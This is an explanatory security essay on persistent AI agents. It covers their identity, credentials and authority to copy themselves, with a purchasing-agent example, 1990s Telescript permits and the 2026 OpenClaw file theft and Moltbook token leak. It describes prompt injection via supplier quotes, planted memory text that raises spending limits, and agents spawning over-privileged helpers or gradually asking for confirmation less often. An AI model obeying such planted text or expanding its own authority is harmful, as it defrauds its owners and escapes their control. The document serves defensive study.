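# Identity, credentials and replication authority as security controls for persistent AI agents

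## What a persistent agent is made of, and why copying it is a security event

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model work on a task by using tools. The program sends the model a description of the job and the available tools, the model's output names a tool, and the program calls it and sends back the result. This loop repeats until the job ends. Developers have usually built agents to start each job from scratch. A persistent agent keeps memories, learned procedures, a name and access rights from one session to the next, and its operator can move it to a different model, program or machine without starting it over. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines the class by what the agent retains, so the program doesn't have to run continuously. A coding assistant that someone opens twice a week qualifies if what it stored in March affects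 what it does in June.

Retention makes such an agent useful, but it also changes what a security team has to check. Checking the current instructions and tool permissions is enough for an agent that resets, but a record from months ago can influence or even authorize what a persistent agent does today. That record is a file, which people and programs can read, change and copy.

### A purchasing agent after a year

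Suppose a furniture maker has run a purchasing agent for a year. The agent collects and compares quotes, places orders up to a limit, and follows up on late deliveries. In that time, the company has switched the underlying language model twice and moved the agent from an office server to a rented cloud machine. The suppliers noticed neither change because the agent kept the same account and files.

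The agent's *adaptive state* is what it picked up on the job. It includes notes, such as that the veneer supplier delivers nine days later than promised. It also includes procedures, such as a script the agent wrote in April to convert quotes into common units, or a rule that orders under €2,000 need no human approval. The difference matters once somebody tampers with the files. A false note about delivery times leads to a bad order, whereas a doctored script runs every time a quote comes in, with whatever access the agent has. Ding and colleagues make the same point about stored skills, and observe that current systems rarely label advice and executable procedures differently.

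The *agent identity* is the record by which other systems recognise the agent and attribute its actions, such as its entry in the procurement system and its account at each supplier. The term does not imply consciousness or personhood, and it does not refer to the agent's description of itself. *Identity Is More Than Recall*, a 2026 benchmark of how faithfully agents keep to a declared character when the underlying model changes, explicitly excludes the question of whether two executions belong to the same *principal*, meaning a person, organisation or agent to which a system grants permissions. A copy of the purchasing agent on a stranger's laptop might describe itself just as faithfully as the original, so a plain identifier works better for security. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an Anthropic employee writing as an individual, proposes an opaque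 identifier that never changes and never passes to another agent. Renaming the agent from "Buyer" to "Procurement Assistant" would not change the identifier.

*Credentials* are the secrets and signed tokens that systems accept as proof of identity or permission. The furniture maker can replace all of them overnight and still have the same agent. *SoulAuth* (2026), a proposed identity system for people and long-lived agents, builds this separation between agent and credentials into its rules. Anyone can type an agent's name, so the name alone should not grant access. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an internet-standards draft by engineers at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, therefore requires a cryptographic link between the identifier and the credential.

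The remaining part is *replication authority*, the permission to start further instances (running copies) of the agent and to decide what they inherit. Before the autumn trade fair, for example, the company lets its agent start three helpers, each with the supplier notes and part of the budget. Often nobody has written this permission down, and whoever can launch a process on the cloud machine has it in practice. Replication authority can also give access to other services. Under Carleton's proposal, an administrator sets a service up once to trust an agent platform. From then on, the service's login server has to accept agents it has never seen before, with permissions that depend on properties the platform asserts about them. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it also means that anyone who can create agents on the platform and choose their properties can create agents that the service will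 let in.

| | An intruder who reads it gains | An intruder who alters it gains | An intruder who copies it gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive state | Prices, contract terms, the company's approval habits | A planted note or script that acts weeks later | An experienced buyer without the year of work |
| Agent identity | The name that suppliers trust, and who vouches for it | Actions logged against the wrong agent, or the intruder's key registered under the right one | A second party using the same name, which logs may not tell apart |
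| Credentials | Immediate access, if the token works for anyone who holds it | Wider or longer access, or a lockout of the rightful agent | The agent's access until expiry or revocation, provided the token needs no private key that stayed behind |
| Replication authority | Knowledge of who can start helpers and what they inherit | Helpers that start with the intruder's instructions or with too much access | The power to start agents that other systems accept as the company's own |

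Anyone who reads a password has also copied it, but reading a list of who may start agents does not copy replication authority, because the list is not much use without the means to start an agent.

### Granting permission and taking it back

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may have what it asks for. When the purchasing agent orders forty sheets of plywood, the procurement system verifies the agent's token and then checks its spending limit. The system can refuse an order even after confirming the agent's identity. *Authority* here means the set of actions that the surrounding systems will let a party take, whatever permissions its own files list.

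Least privilege, the old rule that each party should get only the access its task needs, is hard to apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set that minimum when the necessary actions are not fully predictable at deployment. The furniture maker cannot list in January every supplier that the agent will need by December, so it is tempting to give the agent access to the whole supplier database.

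A principal delegates when it grants part of its authority to another principal. For example, the purchasing manager, who may spend €50,000 a month, might authorise the agent to spend €10,000 of that. OAuth is the widely used standard for such grants. Roughly, the manager logs in and approves the agent's request, an authorisation server issues a token, and the agent presents the token to the procurement system. The agent never receives the manager's password. In the version that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the token identifies both the agent and the person it acts for, so a log can show who bought the plywood and on whose behalf.

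Carleton observes that the person who creates an agent typically isn't authorized to set up credentials for it, so in practice all the agents in an installation often share one credential. If one of them buys plywood, the log doesn't show which one.

Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires. Some designs mostly avoid the need for it by keeping credential lifetimes short. In Carleton's draft, the platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements for it. The agent's remaining access lasts at most as long as the last signed statement plus the access token obtained with it. The draft's example statement is valid for 300 seconds, so if the access token lasted an hour (an assumed figure), a retired agent could keep placing orders for up to 65 minutes. That delay is tolerable for an agent the company no longer needs, but rather long for a stolen one.

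### Restarting, migrating, forking and rolling back

People tend to use "resume" and "fork" for several operations with quite different consequences for who may act. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a system for moving one agent between models and machines without leaving two in charge. It distinguishes these operations in more detail than this section needs, so only the main distinctions are covered here.

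After a restart, the process comes back with the same files, and the same agent holds the same permissions. Migration moves the agent to a new model, program or machine, after which only the new instance may act for it. But the old server still has last month's files, and the old instance may start placing orders again if somebody plugs the server back in. *Fencing* guards against this by making services reject the old instance's requests once a successor has taken over.

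A fork creates two or more successors that run independently, though Zhao and Zhao use the word only for a copy that gets its own identity and private files. They call it replication when the same saved state runs twice at once. The three trade-fair helpers could be either. The company should decide which before they start, because the choice determines whether the suppliers' records will show three names or one, and whose budget each order comes out of.

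Rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Suppose a bad document corrupts the agent's notes on Thursday, and the operator restores Monday's copy. This cleans the notes, but Monday's files also include a budget that the agent has since spent and perhaps a permission that the manager has since withdrawn. The protocol in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) therefore treats a restored agent as a new generation with a new authorisation record, even when its code is identical to the old version's. When an agent forks, the protocol divides its existing authority among the successors without creating more.

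### How a copy becomes a problem of authority

The case for treating copies as security events runs in four steps.

1. An agent's state is data, and copying data costs almost nothing.
2. A copy that includes the agent's name and secrets can present both.
3. Whoever granted the permissions had one holder in mind.
4. So a copy that nobody checks can multiply the agent's authority, or put it in the wrong hands.

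Hardly anyone would dispute the opening step. The agent took a year to learn its suppliers' habits, and duplicating the folder takes seconds.

Whether a copied agent can prove its identity depends on how the operator stores its credentials. Zhao and Zhao point out that if someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier, so it can't be used to determine which one is the continuation. If the directory also holds the passwords, a supplier cannot easily tell the two apart. If the private key is in a security chip on the original machine, or an outside service issues credentials only at run time, the copy has the agent's name but cannot prove that identity to a supplier.

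The argument depends mostly on the third step, where the effect of copying depends on where usage is counted. Suppose the agent may spend €10,000 a month and tracks the total in its own files. Three copies can then spend €30,000 between them without any copy exceeding its limit. If the procurement system keeps the running total instead, the copies share one €10,000 allowance, and the damage is mostly confusion, such as the same plywood arriving three times. Counting doesn't help with permission to read the supplier database, because reading uses nothing up. The concern there is who else can now read it.

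The two halves of the conclusion therefore need different conditions. Copying an agent multiplies its authority when the limits are stored in the copy, and gives that authority to unauthorized people when they obtain the secrets. A stolen folder that contains neither still exposes confidential data, such as those prices a competitor would like to see, but that is a familiar kind of loss.

### Where bad copies come from

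The obvious threat is a thief, who does not need to take the whole agent. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it for a new transaction with a larger amount. Theft is easier for an insider, because an administrator of the cloud machine can read its disk and backups as part of the job. If all the company's agents share a credential, the log will not show which actions came from the administrator's private copy and which came from the original.

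Tools and documents can also be malicious. A supplier's quote can contain an instruction aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Kasselman and colleagues give this as the reason to keep credentials out of the model's reach altogether. Persistence can delay the attack's effect. Ding and colleagues point out that poisoned text can stay in the agent's memory and take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, when a filter on the current input can't catch it.

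The agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. If told to get quotes quickly, it might start more helpers than anyone planned and give each one its full access. Ding and colleagues also cite work in which routine interactions gradually made an agent less likely to stop and ask for confirmation. Other trouble is accidental, as when the cloud machine freezes in the middle of an order, a monitoring program starts a replacement, and the frozen process then resumes and sends the order again.

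There is probably no single defence against all of these. Disk encryption hinders someone who steals the drive but does nothing about the supplier's quote. The guards in Zhao and Zhao's system reject a stale process that checks in with the shared authority records, but Zhao and Zhao say the guards don't protect against a detached or malicious copy with working credentials. Stopping that copy requires fencing at the service, credential revocation or an external authority service.

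### The view that existing identity management is enough

Many specialists would see little new in this. Kasselman and colleagues set out their approach under the heading "Agents are workloads", where a workload is roughly any running software that has to identify itself to other software. Companies already manage identities for such software using mature standards. Kasselman and colleagues argue that people who invent special schemes for agents often duplicate existing mechanisms without knowing it and produce systems that cannot work together. The workload-identity group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has since adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version, which is not yet a finished standard. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, describes treating agents as workloads as the dominant response in the standards community.

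The approach works quite well for the furniture maker. The purchasing agent gets one identifier. An issuing service checks signals about the software and the machine, then provides credentials that soon expire. Where possible, the private key stays in protected hardware. Static API keys, which are permanent passwords for programs, count as bad practice. Someone who copies the folder gets the notes and a name but has no way to prove the name, so the four-step argument fails at the step about secrets.

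This looks like a good defence against theft, but less clearly one against problems involving agents with valid credentials. An agent with a poisoned script is still the right agent, on the right machine, with the right key. The issuing service may examine software integrity and configuration before it issues a credential, but the draft prescribes no particular check, and a memory that changes every day by design is hard to compare with a known good version. An agent that its rightful operator restored from Monday's checkpoint would also pass, as would a helper that the platform started normally. Defenders of the draft can reply that how much a helper may inherit is a matter of policy, which Kasselman and colleagues deliberately leave to each deployment. Somebody still has to write that policy, and something has to enforce it. The draft is also at an early stage. *AI Identity*, from April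 2026, records that the draft's section on security considerations still read "TODO Security", and the July version has two short paragraphs there that refer readers to other specifications.

Another objection is that most agents may not need any of this. Much of what an agent stores is disposable, and many agents serve one trusted user, who would find fine-grained permissions a nuisance. Only 72 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded deal with what entitles a stored item to influence an action, and a sceptic could call that neglect sensible. They answer that governance becomes necessary when state is both retained and consequential, which seems the right test. By that test, the script that places orders needs governance and the note about late veneer does not.

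NIST has not settled whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, or how to issue, update and revoke its keys. These are among the open questions in the project that Booth and colleagues outline, which starts from existing standards and covers only agents inside enterprises, where the operator can see and control more. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk, reports that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), offers a summary of those comments and invites more.

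The cases in the following sections test the workload view. Thefts that short-lived, hardware-bound credentials would have stopped support the view, while failures in which every credential was valid and held by its rightful holder are evidence against it.

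## Mobile agents in the 1990s: permits, cloning and checks on carried state

In the 1990s several companies and laboratories built mobile agents, programs that could stop on one computer, travel over a network with their data, and resume at the next instruction on another. None of these agents contained a language model, and they never came into wide commercial use. But their designers had to decide who was allowed to copy an agent and what the copy was allowed to do, and they documented their decisions in detail.

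### Telescript's permits

General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) is the manual for the best-known of these systems. In its standard example, an agent leaves a user's handheld device, travels to a theatre's "place" (a program that receives visiting agents) and buys tickets from the agent stationed there. Each participating computer ran an engine, which executed the agents and sent them on to other computers.

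In Telescript, agents and places were both "processes", and each process had a two-part name. The first part identified its authority, meaning the person or organisation responsible for it (its principal). The second part distinguished it from that principal's other processes. A process could not falsify or withhold its name. According to *More crypto in real life* (1994), a mailing-list post about the system, when an agent arrived from elsewhere, an engine could verify its authority cryptographically.

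The name established who was responsible, and permits limited what the process could do. A permit had twelve fields.

| Field | What it controlled |
| --- | --- |
| canGo | Travelling to another place |
| canSend | Making clones and sending each to another place |
| canCreate | Constructing another process of the same authority |
| canRestart | Restarting after termination |
| canCharge | Charging another process for a service |
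| canGrant | Increasing certain other processes' capabilities |
| canDeny | Decreasing certain other processes' capabilities |
| age | Maximum lifetime in seconds |
| charges | Maximum spending in "teleclicks", the system's unit of account |
| extent | Maximum size in bytes |
| authenticity | Highest recognised level of authenticity, from 0 to 40 |
| priority | Highest claim on processor time, from –20 to 20 |

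Travel, cloning and construction each had a separate permission, so an owner could send an agent to ten suppliers to collect prices and still forbid it to copy itself. Together, canSend and canCreate amount to a written statement of replication authority, which the furniture maker with the rented cloud machine doesn't have.

Several permits applied to a process at once. Its native permit lasted for life, the operator of a group of machines could add a regional one, each place could add a local one, and the process could put itself under a temporary one. The engine applied the strictest value in each field. If an agent's owner allowed cloning but a place didn't, the agent couldn't clone itself there. Attempting a forbidden action produced an error, but the engine terminated an agent that exceeded the lifetime, size or spending limit in its longer-lasting permits.

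The rule for offspring is the most interesting part. When a process constructed another, the child's permit could not exceed the parent's in any field, and the engine charged the child's spending allowance to the parent. A parent with 1,000 teleclicks left that gave 300 to each of three helpers kept 100 for itself. This accounting would have stopped copies of the purchasing agent from each spending the full monthly limit. (A protocol from 2026 divides budgets among forked agents in a similar spirit.)

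These controls had gaps. The engine deducted a child's allowance from its parent's only if the allowance was finite, so a process with an unlimited allowance could apparently give its child an unlimited one and keep its own. The manual compares the child's allowance with what *remains* of the parent's, but it compares the child's maximum age only with the parent's maximum age, and a new process starts at age zero. Read literally, these rules would let an agent with a maximum age of one hour create a successor in its fifty-ninth minute and give it a full hour, and the successor could do the same. Only an empty allowance or a canCreate set to false would stop this.

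Clones had less varied permits than children. A clone received all the permissions the original held at the time of cloning, including permission to clone, and the original chose only the clone's spending allowance. The clone also got a new identity under the same authority, so anyone reading a log could tell the two apart.

General Magic used a different word, "duplicate", for a copy made by accident during travel, and gave each process a flag to show whether it might be one. But a clone of a possible duplicate did not carry the flag, a flaw the manual lists in an appendix of known safety limitations. Engines also put a "brand" on each agent that entered a region and on every process that resulted from its arrival. The brand was a simple record of lineage, but Telescript came with no tool that used it.

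The same appendix describes some more serious weaknesses. The system didn't authenticate the names of classes, the packages of code that agents borrowed from the places they visited, so a place could offer a falsified class and change how its visitors behaved. A region also set its own prices in teleclicks, and a high enough price would exhaust a visiting agent's permit and terminate the agent. In *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, Tardo and Valente (1996), who worked for Telescript's developer, General Magic, judged the security features sufficient for a first generation of applications under certain operating restrictions.

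According to the manual, the main purpose of permits was to stop processes from using computers and networks in unintended amounts. Permits did not provide complete access control. None of the twelve fields determines which customer records an agent may read, so places and individual objects had to control that themselves.

### State appraisal

A permit protects a host from an agent but does little to protect the agent from a dishonest host, because the host runs the engine that enforces the permit. The host can also change the agent's data before sending it on. The owner can sign the code before departure so that any later host can check that nobody has altered it, but that signature can't cover data the agent collects along the way, such as prices.

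Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996) proposed state appraisal, in which the agent carries a function that examines its current data and works out which permissions it should have. Each new host runs this function before letting the agent do anything. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for NIST, explain that both the programmer and the owner can write such functions, and that each signs the agent so that a host along the way can't rewrite them undetected. The receiving host then combines the result with its own policy. The agent can lose all its permissions if its data break a fixed rule, or only some of them if the failure is milder.

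Suppose that in 1996 a furniture maker sends out an agent to buy veneer for at most $2,000. The agent will visit two suppliers and then a bank's server, where it pays. It carries a spending limit, a list of quotes and the name and price of the chosen supplier. The owner signs an appraisal function with three rules:

1. If the limit is anything other than $2,000, or the chosen price is above it, grant nothing.
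2. If there are fewer than two quotes, allow the agent to look up the account balance but not to pay.
3. Otherwise, allow one payment of the chosen price.

The first supplier quotes $1,900. The second quotes $4,600 and, because the agent is now running on its machine, the supplier changes the agent's limit to $5,000 and enters itself as the chosen supplier. When the agent reaches the bank, its signatures are still valid because the code has not changed. The bank then runs the appraisal function, which finds the $5,000 limit and grants the agent no permits. The trip is wasted, but the furniture maker loses no money.

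The first rule in effect puts the limit in the signed code, where a careful programmer might say it belonged from the start. Data that must change is harder to protect. Suppose the second supplier leaves the limit alone, raises its competitor's quote from $1,900 to $1,990, and offers the veneer at $1,950. Both prices are plausible, there are two quotes, and the total is under the limit, so the bank pays. Jansen and Karygiannis doubt how well appraisal would work in practice, because whoever writes the rules has to foresee the harmful changes. Appraisal's inventors also conceded that deceptive results can't always be told from normal ones.

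Another technique in their report would catch this fraud. Each host signs the result it adds and links it to all earlier results and to the next host on the route, so the second supplier could not alter the first quote without breaking the chain. Neither technique stops a host from lying in its own quote.

Appraisal also works only if the next host is honest enough to run the check. In a follow-up paper, Berkovits, Guttman and Swarup (1998) added a way to certify that a given server may run an agent on its sender's behalf. This partly addresses the question of who may start an instance, since a copy on an uncertified server would have no such permission to show, but it depends on other servers checking for that permission.

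### What NIST warned about in 1999

Jansen and Karygiannis's catalogue of threats and proposed defences contains no measurements of real attacks, but it is still useful because it separates dangers that people now tend to group under "agent identity".

*Masquerade* means claiming another party's identity. An agent might do this to get access or to shift the blame for something it has done. Hosts can do it too. According to the report, a host posing as a trusted one is more dangerous than an agent posing as another agent, because the host receives its victim's code and data, while the agent can deceive its victim only through messages and actions.

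Someone who intercepts an agent in transit doesn't need a false name to clone it, or to record its "buy" order and send it several times so that the agent buys more than its owner intended. A signature alone won't reveal this, since the copied order did come from the agent. The seller needs a way to recognise an order it has already filled, such as a serial number.

Hostile hosts were the hardest problem. A host can watch every instruction that a visiting agent executes and read all of its unencrypted data. Yee (1997) wrote in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that, with the standard designs, an agent had no hope of keeping a cryptographic key secret from a malicious server. In their NIST report, Jansen and Karygiannis describe encrypting the signing procedure itself, so that a host could run it without learning the key inside, but they note that this doesn't prevent replay. A more general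 weakness, it seems to me, is that a program that signs for whoever runs it is itself a kind of bearer token.

They advised giving the travelling part less authority and moving the agent less when the task is more sensitive. For example, a "window shopping" agent visits the sellers and collects prices, while a second agent stays on a trusted machine, completes the purchase and signs with its private key. If a seller captures the window shopper, the owner loses only a list of prices. Kasselman and colleagues' rule that credentials should stay out of the model's reach rests on much the same reasoning, with the language model in place of the travelling program.

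NIST withdrew the report on 1 August 2018, explaining that current environments and technologies were significantly more complex than those the report covered.

### What language models changed

The old designs depended on a fairly clean division between code and data. The code stayed the same, so its author could sign it, while the changing data was stored in named, typed variables. A spending limit, for example, was a number in a known location, so the appraisal function could compare it with another number.

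A persistent agent built on a language model keeps part of its behaviour in ordinary sentences. A rule such as "Orders under €2,000 need no human approval" can appear anywhere in its notes, in any wording. Someone who wants the limit raised could leave that rule unedited and plant a remark that the finance department has stopped checking veneer orders. This changes no variable, and nobody can list in advance all the sentences that would have the same effect. Trained weights are also hard to check, even though they are numbers, because no one knows which values to forbid and training can pass on traits that are hard to see in the data.

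Signing is also harder, because the purchasing agent's code now changes in use as the agent writes and rewrites its own scripts. The owner can sign each approved version, but someone has to review every one.

The sharpest difference between 1990s mobile agents and language-model agents is whether the platform can stop them from treating data as instructions. Jansen and Karygiannis say that an agent platform should refuse certain commands, such as one to execute an arbitrary string of data as a program. A 1990s designer would have considered this a basic precaution. A language-model agent does something close to executing data whenever it follows an instruction that it found in a document. The platform can't simply forbid this, because the agent's job includes tasks such as reading a supplier's email and acting on it.

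A Telescript agent travelled to the seller's computer, while today's purchasing agent usually stays on a machine its owner chose and sends requests to the seller over the network, so the seller never holds the agent's files. A hostile host is therefore a smaller worry than it was in 1999, though it is still a risk for anyone who rents the machine from somebody else.

The older agents were less transparent than they may seem. The falsified quote passed the appraisal function even though every variable had a proper type. Appraisal also still works for the structured parts of a modern agent, such as a budget in a database or a list of approved scripts with their fingerprints. A second language model could read the notes and judge whether they look safe. That might catch crude tampering, but the attacker's text could mislead the second model too.

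Permits remain more useful than appraisal because the engine could enforce them without interpreting the agent's workings. To enforce canCreate, it only had to detect a process trying to construct another one. The same check works for any agent, provided that every way of starting a process goes through the component that does the checking. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by spellboundproductions on Telescript and current AI agents, praises Telescript for building such limits into its structure, while today's AI companies mostly offer promises. That praise is fair for limits on resources and copying. But permits don't stop an agent from making a permitted purchase for a bad reason, and a permit would also have let the altered veneer quote through.

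## The theft of an OpenClaw agent's files in February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read files, run commands and use its owner's accounts. The project first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, was briefly called Moltbot, and by mid-February 2026 had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Hacker News.

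A program called the gateway runs on the owner's machine, connects the chat apps to the model and the tools, and controls who may give the agent orders. Most of what the agent retains is in ordinary local files. The .openclaw folder contains the settings and credentials and, by default, a "workspace" subfolder with the agent's instructions and memories. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* advises owners to back up the workspace to a private repository and keep the credentials out of it. But a program that copies the whole .openclaw folder gets both the workspace and the credentials.

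In January 2026, eighteen days before the theft, Hudson Rock, a company that sells intelligence about stolen credentials, predicted trouble with the agent. Its *ClawdBot* (2026) pointed out that the agent kept memories and login tokens as plain text, which any program running under the owner's account could often read.

### What the malware took

An infostealer is malware that collects passwords, browser logins and files from a computer and sends them to its operator. After finding that one had copied a victim's OpenClaw files, Hudson Rock published screenshots of them. Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials* dates the infection to 13 February 2026, citing the news site BleepingComputer. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News that the malware was likely a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since late 2018.

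The malware had no component made for OpenClaw. According to Hudson Rock, it used a broad routine that looks for sensitive file types and for folders with particular names, "like .openclaw". That example leaves some doubt about whether the theft was untargeted. The project had been renamed OpenClaw only a couple of weeks earlier, so if ".openclaw" was on the malware's list, somebody had added it recently. If the file types alone triggered the copying, the thief got OpenClaw's files by luck, as Hudson Rock says. Either way, Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* goes beyond the evidence in describing thieves as "actively hunting" for these secrets.

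| File | What Hudson Rock saw | What Hudson Rock inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| openclaw.json | An email address, the workspace's location and the gateway token | A thief could connect to the agent remotely if its port is exposed, or pose as the owner's client program |
| device.json | The device's public and private keys | A thief could sign messages as the device, and potentially pass "Safe Device" checks and reach encrypted logs or paired cloud services |
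| soul.md | Instructions on how the agent should behave | The memory files likely contain sensitive daily logs |
| AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md | That the malware took them | They hold private messages, calendar entries and a "blueprint of the user's life" |

Hudson Rock does not report that anyone has used these files. Its warning of a "total compromise of the user's digital identity" rests on a risk assessment that its own AI system generated from the files. The screenshots are decent evidence that the theft happened. The right-hand column contains only Hudson Rock's judgements about what could follow, which are based on a single victim. The company also sells protection against such harm.

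Hudson Rock also expected infostealer developers to write dedicated modules for agents, and that forecast has held up fairly well. *Anthropic Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered malware that steals logged-in Claude sessions and uses up the victims' paid allowances. In October, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reported that the security company Symantec had warned of new versions of a stealer called Aoki, which take keys and tokens from several popular coding assistants. In both cases the malware steals access to AI services, which thieves know how to use or sell, while evidence of a market for agents' memories is harder to find.

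### What a thief could do with each file

The gateway token in openclaw.json is a shared password for the gateway. Under OpenClaw's documented trust model, the gateway trusts any authenticated caller, and by default the agent runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval.

Connecting remotely is harder because the thief needs a network route to the gateway, whose port SC Media's *Infostealer exfiltrates sensitive OpenClaw files* identifies as 18789. On an ordinary installation the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, though the container images (pre-packaged installations, often for servers) open it more widely by default. Many owners have evidently opened it themselves, since the security company SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of exposed instances. Hudson Rock does not establish whether this victim's instance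 was exposed.

The token alone may not be enough either. In current versions, OpenClaw also requires each client to sign a fresh challenge with its device key, and the owner must approve any device the gateway hasn't seen before, so a stranger with only the token would be left waiting for approval. But this thief also had device.json. If the key in it belonged to an approved device, the two files together would satisfy both checks, and the thief would need only an open port. These rules come from documentation published after the theft, so the February version may have been more lenient.

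Replacing the token makes the stolen copy useless. The owner has to replace the private key separately, by generating a new pair, approving the new device and removing the old one. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, the project's checklist for a suspected break-in, covers the gateway token, the passwords of remote clients and the keys for outside services, but not the device key. The old key cannot open a connection without a valid token, but the omission could matter if the thief also had the separate token that the gateway issues to each approved device. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) records a past flaw that left existing connections open even after the owner replaced that token. The checklist sensibly starts with stopping the gateway.

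The gateway token could also leak through the setup codes that owners used to connect new devices. Until version 2026.3.12, these codes contained the long-lived token itself, according to OSV's *GHSA-7h7g-x2px-94hj*. Anyone who found a code in a chat or a screenshot could extract the token and reuse it. An owner could therefore leak the token by sending himself a setup code, even if his computer had not been compromised.

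Other credentials in the same folder are probably worth more to a thief who wants to act quickly. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists where OpenClaw keeps keys for model providers and logins for chat services. A model provider's key is typically a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so the thief can use it without reaching the victim's machine. Hudson Rock does not list those files among the stolen ones, but it says that the malware captured the agent's entire operational context. The owner should assume that these credentials were stolen and replace them all.

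The file soul.md contains no secret to replace. It sets the agent's tone and specifies when to act on its own and when to ask. The stolen copy instructs the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading, organising and learning. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains almost the same sentence, along with a reminder that the agent has access to someone's messages, files and calendar. Hudson Rock concludes from the instruction that the memories were probably sensitive, but the victim may never have edited the file, in which case it reveals almost nothing about him. An edited copy would be more useful to a thief because it might show which requests the agent carries out without checking.

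The memory files could well be the most valuable part of the theft, and they are also the part with the least evidence. AGENTS.md is meant for operating rules and MEMORY.md for lasting facts. Hudson Rock shows that the malware took them but doesn't publish their contents. In its January article, the memory file containing a company VPN password is a reconstruction of what thieves might find, not a victim's file.

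### Replaceable keys and irretrievable memories

An owner can make the stolen credentials useless in an afternoon by replacing everything on the list, because every service will then reject the old ones. The owner can't revoke MEMORY.md this way, because the thief can read the stolen copy without going through any outside service. Deleting the file from the owner's computer doesn't affect that copy.

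Suppose the file contains the owner's VPN password, the name of the hospital he works for, and the fact that he logs in to its billing system on Friday mornings. He can change the password in a minute, but he is unlikely to change employers, and the remaining facts would help someone write a convincing email on a Friday morning. Other memories, such as the time of next week's dentist appointment, go stale on their own. The furniture maker's purchasing agent would have both lasting and short-lived information. This year's veneer prices would lose their value to a competitor fairly soon, but the highest price the company has ever been willing to accept would not.

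The thief could also run a copy of the agent by loading the stolen instructions and memories into a fresh installation and connecting it to his own model account. The copy would have the same information as the original. Once the owner has replaced the keys, the copy could still imitate the original's messages to a colleague, but couldn't send them from the owner's account.

So the theft of an agent's credentials and the theft of its memories call for precautions at different times. Good key management can limit the damage after the event, whereas for memories most of the work has to come before it. OpenClaw's own advice is to delete old transcripts that nobody needs. That does reduce what a thief can take, at the price of an agent that remembers less, and remembering is why people run it. (An intruder who can write to the memory files as well as read them could plant false memories in the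 original agent, which is a separate problem.)

### Moltbook

Two weeks before the theft, many more agents lost control of their names without any malware. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, mainly those that run on OpenClaw. *Hacking Moltbook*, by researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how they found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may read which rows. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in it.

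The database contained 1.5 million authentication tokens. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or roughly 88 agents each. Every agent's record included its token in readable form. Anyone who sent that token to Moltbook could post and send messages as the agent, with whatever reputation it had built up, because the site had no other way to recognise an agent.

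Anyone could register agents in a loop without limit, and people could post as "agents" with a simple web request. The records therefore did not prove that an AI system was behind an account or, once the tokens were exposed, that the same party was still using it.

Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook closed the last hole by 01:00 the next day, after four rounds of fixes. Closing the database prevented further copying but did not invalidate tokens that had already been copied. That would require issuing new tokens to all 1.5 million agents, a step the published timeline doesn't include. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had also discovered the flaw independently. A service can avoid most of this problem by storing only a one-way fingerprint of each token, which lets it check incoming tokens but can't be used in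 place of a token if stolen.

The leak also exposed credentials for services other than Moltbook. Some of the 4,060 private conversations in the database contained OpenAI keys that agents had sent each other in plain text. The agents had thereby copied the keys to a server the keys' owners didn't control, however carefully the owners had stored them on their own machines.

### Protecting the files, and what stays open while the agent runs

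Several defences would have limited what the thief gained in February. They all work better against someone who copies files and leaves than against malware that stays on the machine while the agent is working.

One defence is to keep the private key in a security chip, which signs data for the computer but never releases the key. A thief who copied device.json then couldn't use it to sign anything. This would suit OpenClaw's challenge procedure well, because the gateway needs only the signature, not the key. However, malware running under the owner's account can often use the chip just as the agent does, and the gateway can't distinguish their signatures. The malware must stay on the machine to do this, which gives the owner a chance to find it. Requiring a fingerprint for each signature would help, but isn't practical for an agent that works overnight while its owner is asleep. The chip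 also doesn't protect the gateway token unless the gateway accepts the token only with proof that the sender holds the key (a sender-constrained token).

A chip can't replace memories with a signature, so they need another form of protection. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk, but that doesn't stop an infostealer that runs after the owner has logged in, when the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. OpenClaw's other recommendation, a separate user account for the gateway on shared machines, seems more useful here. Malware that arrives through the owner's browser would then need administrator rights, or a flaw in the system, to read the agent's folder.

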